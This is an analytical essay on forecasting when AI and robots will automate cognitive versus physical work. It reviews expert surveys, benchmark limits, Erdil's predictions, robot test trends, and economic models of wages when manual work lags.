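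A smaller panel in 2019 also put laundry before theorems. For one version of the questions, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of five years for laundry, from three people, and about 22 years for theorems, from two. Those two answered 3.5 and 40 years, so the median is far from both.

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked what share of all paid tasks machines could feasibly do, rather than asking about particular tasks. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast for an even chance of automating 90% of tasks was 25 years.

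It is hard to say whether the 40% was right for 2023, because nobody agrees on a list of tasks or on what counts as doing one. Anthropic's estimate that robots or language models could help with 80% of work by 2026 is weak confirmation, because much of that help means speeding up a worker. Individual answers covered the whole range of possibilities, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the question of little use for quantitative forecasting. They also asked how likely near-term events were, such as the availability of driverless cars, and 41 of the 157 experts gave at least one of these events a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

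A more recent panel did somewhat better on mathematics. In autumn 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year later. The panel also expected driverless cars to provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

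### Good scores and unfinished work

Forecasters who distrust expert opinion often turn to benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains why these can also mislead. OpenAI's GDPval, built with the help of hundreds of experts, tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched those experts soon after the benchmark's release, yet the effects on the economy remained small. Test designers need tasks that they can run and mark quickly, so they leave out the vague instructions, missing context and repeated revisions that are common in real work.

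The essay instead proposes giving AI agents real tasks from one's own job and repeating the exercise as the agents improve. An Epoch AI employee tried three tasks in early 2026. In the first, an agent rebuilt the website for an economic model with more than forty settings. The site worked, but its growth figures were badly wrong. In the second, an agent wrote a newsletter article, but after about forty comments the draft still had so many small faults that starting again seemed easier. The third task was to copy a finished article onto two websites, which takes a person two tedious hours. One agent copied the main text to the first site but made up the footnotes.

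The employee gave machines an even chance of succeeding at the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article around the end of 2028. He found the article easier to produce than the website but expected machines to master it later, because good writing is hard to score. His judgement of these three tasks captures failures that a tidy test would exclude, though it doesn't measure a labour market.

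Even success on all three wouldn't mean the job had disappeared. If a model starts writing better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the staff still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups during the recording. Forecasts that a job will disappear once machines can do its best-known task are usually too early, because the remaining tasks become the bottleneck.

### Erdil's list after two years

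In December 2024 Erdil used his evolutionary argument to predict which work machines would take over relatively early and which would take longer to automate. Two years is a short time to test these predictions, and some of what he predicted was already partly visible when he wrote.

| Erdil's prediction | Already visible in December 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science early | AlphaProof had come within a point of olympiad gold | Clear hit in mathematics, partial in science |
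| Software engineering early | Programmers widely used AI assistants | Hit for much of the coding, less clear for whole jobs |
| Novels, music and digital art early | Image and music generators were popular | Partial, since clients would still reject most of the best model's freelance projects |
| Parts of senior management early | Very little | No clear evidence |
| Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later | Robots could do little of this work | Correct so far |

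Erdil's most impressive forecast was about mathematics. Only 14 months before he wrote, the researchers in the 2023 survey had predicted that machines would not prove publishable theorems for more than twenty years. Unlike them, he had seen AlphaProof do well in a contest for school students, but he also judged correctly what that result meant. Progress could have stalled there, as it did with Simon's programs, but models were settling research problems within two years.

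The prediction about plumbers has been correct so far, as most forecasts of no change are. Anyone who expected 2026 to resemble 2024 would have made the same prediction, whatever they thought about evolution.

Erdil's forecast for management could best distinguish his theory from its rivals. Management is a recent skill at which people differ greatly, so he expected AI to help early, mainly by making managers more productive. A rival theory, that AI progresses fastest where results are easy to check, predicts slow progress because strategic decisions are hard to check. The lack of visible progress slightly favours the rival theory. But Erdil warned that data on management would be scarce, and firms rarely publish how their executives reach decisions.

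In March 2025, Erdil advised forecasters to reason from what a task demands, except for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For those, he thought extrapolating past progress works well. He didn't trust extrapolation to anticipate new abilities, and gave the example of a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table included neither programming nor mathematics, two of the abilities that stood out nine years later.

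Another of his examples is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect 20% of tasks, automation is cost-effective for 23% of those, and costs on them fall by 15%. Multiplying the shares gives 4.6% of tasks, each about 17.6% more productive, for a total gain of 0.8%. The calculation is sound if AI stays roughly as it was at the time of the estimate. Erdil objects that most of the gains over ten years will come from tasks that were not in the 20% at the start.

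His comparison of the two methods favours his own, because the extrapolations he criticises have already failed, while his most famous example of the alternative, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, isn't due yet. Moravec also reasoned from the brain's computing power. In *Robot* (1999), he expected general-purpose robots with roughly a lizard's intelligence by 2010. Computers became fast enough, but no such robots appeared.

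### Forty years or nine months

Two current trends suggest very different dates for when robots will take over manual work. Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling as they have, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks. But in XDOF's tests with real robots, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

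The success rate can't keep doubling, since two more doublings would take it to 165%. A forecaster can instead extrapolate the odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds rose 2.9-fold, from 0.24 to 0.70. If they rose by the same factor every eleven weeks, the success rate would be about 67% at the end of January 2027, 85% in mid-April, 94% around the end of June and 98% by September.

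This line passes through only two points, and OpenAI chose when to release both models. Companies release models when they have improved, so the interval between two releases may exaggerate the usual pace. Average scores can also rise a lot while models still fail some tasks. In the simulated humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, every model could walk the robot to its goal every time, but none could finish loading the laundry. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 on that test although it succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts, because it received partial credit for unfinished ones.

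Test scores also depend on the tools that testers give a model. In experiments Anthropic published in 2026, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Gains in one part of a job also may not extend to the part that matters. In Project Fetch, the robot-dog experiment, Claude became about 20 times as fast as the best human team, but Anthropic reports that the newest models still struggled with the fetching itself, which required moving a beach ball precisely.

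The 40-year figure may mislead in the opposite direction. It is based on the assumption that robots will keep getting about 3% cheaper each year, a rate from a period when engineers programmed most of them for one job at a time. On XDOF's tests, the cost of a task fell as much in eleven weeks as it would in about 24 years at that rate, if each attempt costs the same and failed attempts do no damage.

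The test trend is mainly evidence about technical difficulty and the price trend about economic difficulty. A plumber's job depends on both, but combining the trends does not justify concluding that the 40 years will shrink to a few months. Anthropic's estimate mostly concerns tasks that robots can already do, in settings that suit them. A warehouse robot that succeeds 99% of the time has almost nothing to gain from a better success rate, so its costs can fall only if it gets cheaper, faster or easier to supervise. Robots usually fail XDOF's tasks, but even there the possible saving is limited. Going from 2.4 attempts per success to one would cut the cost by another 59%, and then there would be no failures left to remove.

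### What to ask about a task

Judging tasks by how hard they are for people led Frey and Osborne's algorithm to rank roofers among the workers most likely to be automated, and seems to have led the survey researchers to place proving theorems among the last tasks to be automated. A better starting question is whether anyone has recorded the task in a form that includes what the worker responds to. For a seized nut, that means forces as well as pictures. If there are few such recordings, a forecaster can ask whether a machine could make its own attempts, how long each new attempt would take to set up, and how the machine would detect success.

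For physical work, the forecaster also needs to know what a failure would break and whether the machine could pause partway through to compute its next step. If the owner can rebuild the setting, as a laboratory does when it switches from flasks to plates, the relevant task is the simpler one that remains. Finally, the forecaster needs to compare the worker's wage with the full cost of the machine, including supervision and damage.

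Asking these questions in 2016 would have given forecasters little reason to put theorems 38 years after laundry. A program could already check a formal proof at almost no cost, and a failed proof harmed nobody. A failed fold was harmless too, but few recordings captured how cloth feels in the hand, and it was difficult to judge automatically whether a fold was neat. The questions wouldn't have produced the date 2026, however, because they can't be used to predict when somebody will invent a better method. To predict dates, a forecaster has to keep measuring, preferably by giving machines the same real jobs every few months and recording the failures.

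## Economic models in which physical work lags

Economists have built several models of what would happen to output and wages if AI systems did most office work years before robots could do most manual work. Because the models assume this gap, or assume that it eventually closes, they give no evidence that it exists. In these models, the same gap could make plumbers much richer or much poorer, depending on a few other assumptions.

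### Output that needs both kinds of work

Economists call two inputs complements if plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A firm with a thousand architect's drawings and one bricklayer will still finish very few houses. A simple formula with this property is

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P),

where Y is output, C is cognitive work and P is physical work. When C and P are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises C tenfold, output rises only to 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. Even with unlimited cognitive work, the 0.5/P would remain, so output could never exceed 2.

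Income shifts towards physical work, the scarce input. If employers pay for each kind of work according to how much a little more of it would add to output, physical work's share of income rises from 50% to 91% (0.5 ÷ 0.55).

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In this formula it is 0.5, and other values give very different economies after the same tenfold rise in C.

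| Elasticity | Output (1 before) | Highest possible output | Physical work's share of income | Pay for a unit of physical work (1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.33 | No limit | 24% | 2.1 |

Physical workers gain in every row, provided their number does not grow. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that automating all remote work would at least double the economy and could increase it more than tenfold. It argues that the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is probably high. But people make the easiest substitutions first, so the easy switch from office meetings to video calls is weak evidence that anything digital could replace a plumber.

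The top row is an extreme case of an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more goods than before. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending goes to the work whose productivity grows most slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, although it occurs as a society gets richer. In the top row, physical work becomes 100 times as expensive relative to cognitive work. A household might get a contract drafted for pennies and spend most of its budget on repairs and care.

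### A limit on wages

In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the gap eventually closes. Restrepo's two main assumptions are that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing power then grows without limit. He includes physical work by assuming that computers can control whatever machines the work requires.

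Restrepo divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can keep growing only if the amount of bottleneck work increases or its value rises without limit. His possible examples include providing food and shelter, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, so plumbing would probably qualify. The economy can outgrow supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

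In the long run, machines do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did plumbing, the amount of plumbing would stay fixed while everything else grew, so moving some computing power to plumbing would raise output. People may still work alongside the machines, but the cost of computing limits their pay. If the computing needed to do a plumber's work for a year costs $40,000, customers won't pay a plumber more than that, however rich the economy becomes. Pay doesn't fall to zero either, because a plumber's work frees computing power for other uses.

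In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero. He values a person's work at up to about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the work of ten billion people would equal at most about 10²⁸ operations a second, while he cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Total wages would still be at least as high as in an economy without AI, because workers could otherwise leave and recreate that economy among themselves.

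In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that this guarantee compares full automation with no automation. Workers in today's partly automated economy might still lose from full automation. The guarantee also fails if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land or minerals, as Restrepo acknowledges.

The model allows for a lag before this outcome. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, workers who can do it may earn a large premium, but their pay drops suddenly once machines can do the last of their tasks. If the lag comes from a shortage of computing power, pay adjusts gradually.

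Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than machines for some computer-vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. They also used ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar rules on which the best AI then scored 16%, to suggest that some abilities might need vastly more computing. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the test's successor, which weakens that example.

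### A gap that never closes

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara changes Restrepo's assumption about physical work. He assumes that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones, and that at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing. He sets the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work at 1, which keeps each kind's share of income fixed. If physical work's share is 50%, workers keep half of all income forever, even after machines have taken over all the cognitive work.

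In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero if computing power keeps growing and every physical task can be automated with a finite amount of it, however large. Physical work therefore protects workers permanently only if some task is impossible to automate or computing power stops growing. Moravec's paradox implies neither, and Moravec himself expected robots to catch up once computers were fast enough.

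In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. The lag of about 81 years is how long computing power takes to grow ten-million-fold at that rate. But the estimates Bara cites for the two kinds of work allow any ratio from 100 to ten million, and he used the highest.

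| Computing for physical work, relative to cognitive work | Lag if computing grows 22% a year | Lag if computing doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 3 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 12 years |

It is also doubtful that computing power is the main obstacle. Bara cites Erdil's essay for the requirements of physical work, but Erdil concluded that the brain's advantage comes from better algorithms rather than more computation. If robots mainly lack good algorithms or recordings of touch, a new method could end the lag without more computing power. Plumbers would then fit Restrepo's more abrupt case, and their high premium could vanish quickly.

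### Intelligence with nothing left to improve

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), Konrad Kording, who studies brains and AI, and the economist Ioana Marinescu derive a limit on output without assuming that any task is impossible. They argue that intelligence mainly helps people make good use of physical resources. A better recipe may save a cook time and ingredients, but once the kitchen wastes nothing, further improvements to the recipe won't produce more meals.

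They divide work by whether someone could do it remotely, so surgery and classroom teaching count as physical. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between these two sectors. They use 0.6, a figure for how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing. With that elasticity and equal weights, output in the earlier example could reach at most about 2.8, instead of 2.

In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, the amount of AI is fixed while it takes over more and more of the remote tasks. Wages rise at first, because cheap intelligence makes everyone more productive, and later fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate this rise and fall, so it is not really a finding. When they raised the weight on physical work from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rose throughout. Wages also didn't fall in the main version of the model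 when the amount of AI kept doubling, whether every six months or every two years.

In their model, automation can lower wages only if it raises the share of workers in physical jobs. A forecaster can track that share without knowing the weights.

Kording and Marinescu assume that robots don't replace physical workers on a large scale, because robot prices fall much more slowly than the price of AI. If that assumption fails, they suggest dividing the economy instead into work that machines can do profitably and work they can't. The mathematics would still apply, but the model would no longer be about physical work, and the scarce workers might be judges or singers.

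### Office workers looking for manual jobs

Manual workers' gains could disappear if enough displaced office workers moved into physical work, and the risk is greatest when AI replaces office workers without producing much more than they did. In the formula at the start of this section, pay for physical work depends on the ratio of C to P. Suppose displaced office workers double the amount of physical work. If AI has raised C tenfold, manual pay is still 2.8 times its original level, compared with 3.3 times if nobody had moved. If AI has only doubled C, manual pay returns to its original level. If AI only replaces the office workers' output, leaving C unchanged, manual pay falls by 56%.

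Crowding takes time, because an accountant can't become an electrician in a week. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes this friction in a model where AI automates only cognitive work. It too uses an elasticity of 0.5, but between individual tasks. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Pay is 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 33.6% higher in all others, while 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. The paper assigns no probability to this scenario, and pay in the manual trades has not outpaced cognitive pay like this so far.

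Some manual workers would face more competition than others. Korinek and colleagues report that 28% of unemployed sales and office workers who find a job take one outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. Newcomers would probably go first to jobs that need little training, so nursing assistants might face more competition from them than licensed plumbers would. The model can't show this because it gives everyone outside the cognitive occupations the same wage. It also counts registered nurses as cognitive workers and nursing assistants as non-cognitive, although both look after the same patients.

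Wages also depend on how readily investors supply capital. AI needs data centres and equipment, and if investors are slow to supply them, the owners of that capital take more of the gains. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% above its level without AI, but 9.2% below it if the supply of capital is much less responsive.

### Products that need less handling

Firms might also respond to expensive manual work by avoiding it. A clinic can replace some visits with video calls, and a builder can order a bathroom with the pipes already fitted. This corresponds to moving down the rows of the first table, where output is higher but physical work's share of income falls from 91% towards 24%.

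Kording and Marinescu find the same conflict between output and wages. When they raised the elasticity to 1.33 and had AI double every two years, wages fell before AI had taken over all remote tasks. Wages later grew without limit because intelligence could increasingly replace physical work. They suggest that governments could tax virtual substitutes for physical goods and in-person services during the transition. This would protect wages but reduce output somewhat.

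Since redesign does little for existing buildings, manual pay might hold up better in repair than in new construction, even though plumbers do both.

### A rapid build-up of robots

All these effects would be brief if AI quickly removed the lag. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that it would. He starts from an AI that can do every remote job at a competitive cost. Those jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so he thinks such an AI could also control a robot. He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. Factories need dexterity today largely because engineers designed them for workers with hands.

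A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would then pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Binder used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy without human workers could grow. If it reinvested all its output, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. *The industrial explosion* also suggests that robots able to build more robots could double in number in about a year, whereas the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

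Binder expects a slower start, since few of the necessary robots or factories exist. Total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. Even so, annual robot production might reach tens of millions within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* includes a simple extrapolation of recent trends that gives about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but Epoch AI considers that figure very speculative because current growth is probably abnormal.

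He answers the argument from complements by saying that freed workers can do whatever machines can't. If people still had to handle one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The calculation holds if the workers can learn the task and get to where it needs doing, but it is less reassuring if the task takes years of training.

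The six-week figure depends on robots working as fast as people. In one simulated test, GPT-6 Astra spent at least 40 times as long computing its movements as making them. A robot that took 40 times as long as a worker would need more than four and a half years to pay for itself, even if it never failed or broke down. Binder can reply that the AI he has in mind would be far better than today's, but then his argument depends on when that AI arrives.

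Newman is sceptical of forecasts that AI in data centres will soon lead to robots that can do all physical labour, including building more robots. He argues that people can see AI's progress in office work by using it, whereas progress in robotics is mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, and there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT. He published this two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. General-purpose models have since removed some of the obstacles he lists in perception and planning, which supports Binder's position, but they haven't produced a robot hand that is both durable and as sensitive as a human one.

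Abundant AI researchers might design such a hand, but someone would still have to build and test it. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks continue to hold research back. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They think this is probably a minimum, because they leave out some ways research and automation could speed each other up. Their model also excludes rapid advances in robotics, so it can't be used to estimate how fast AI would improve robots.

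Binder's forecast is also compatible with automation lagging for a long time in homes and hospitals. The growth he calculates comes from construction, mining, machining and assembly, mostly in places that engineers can set up to suit machines. He notes that the speed of this growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Robots could multiply in factories for years while people still repaired old sinks and turned patients in bed.
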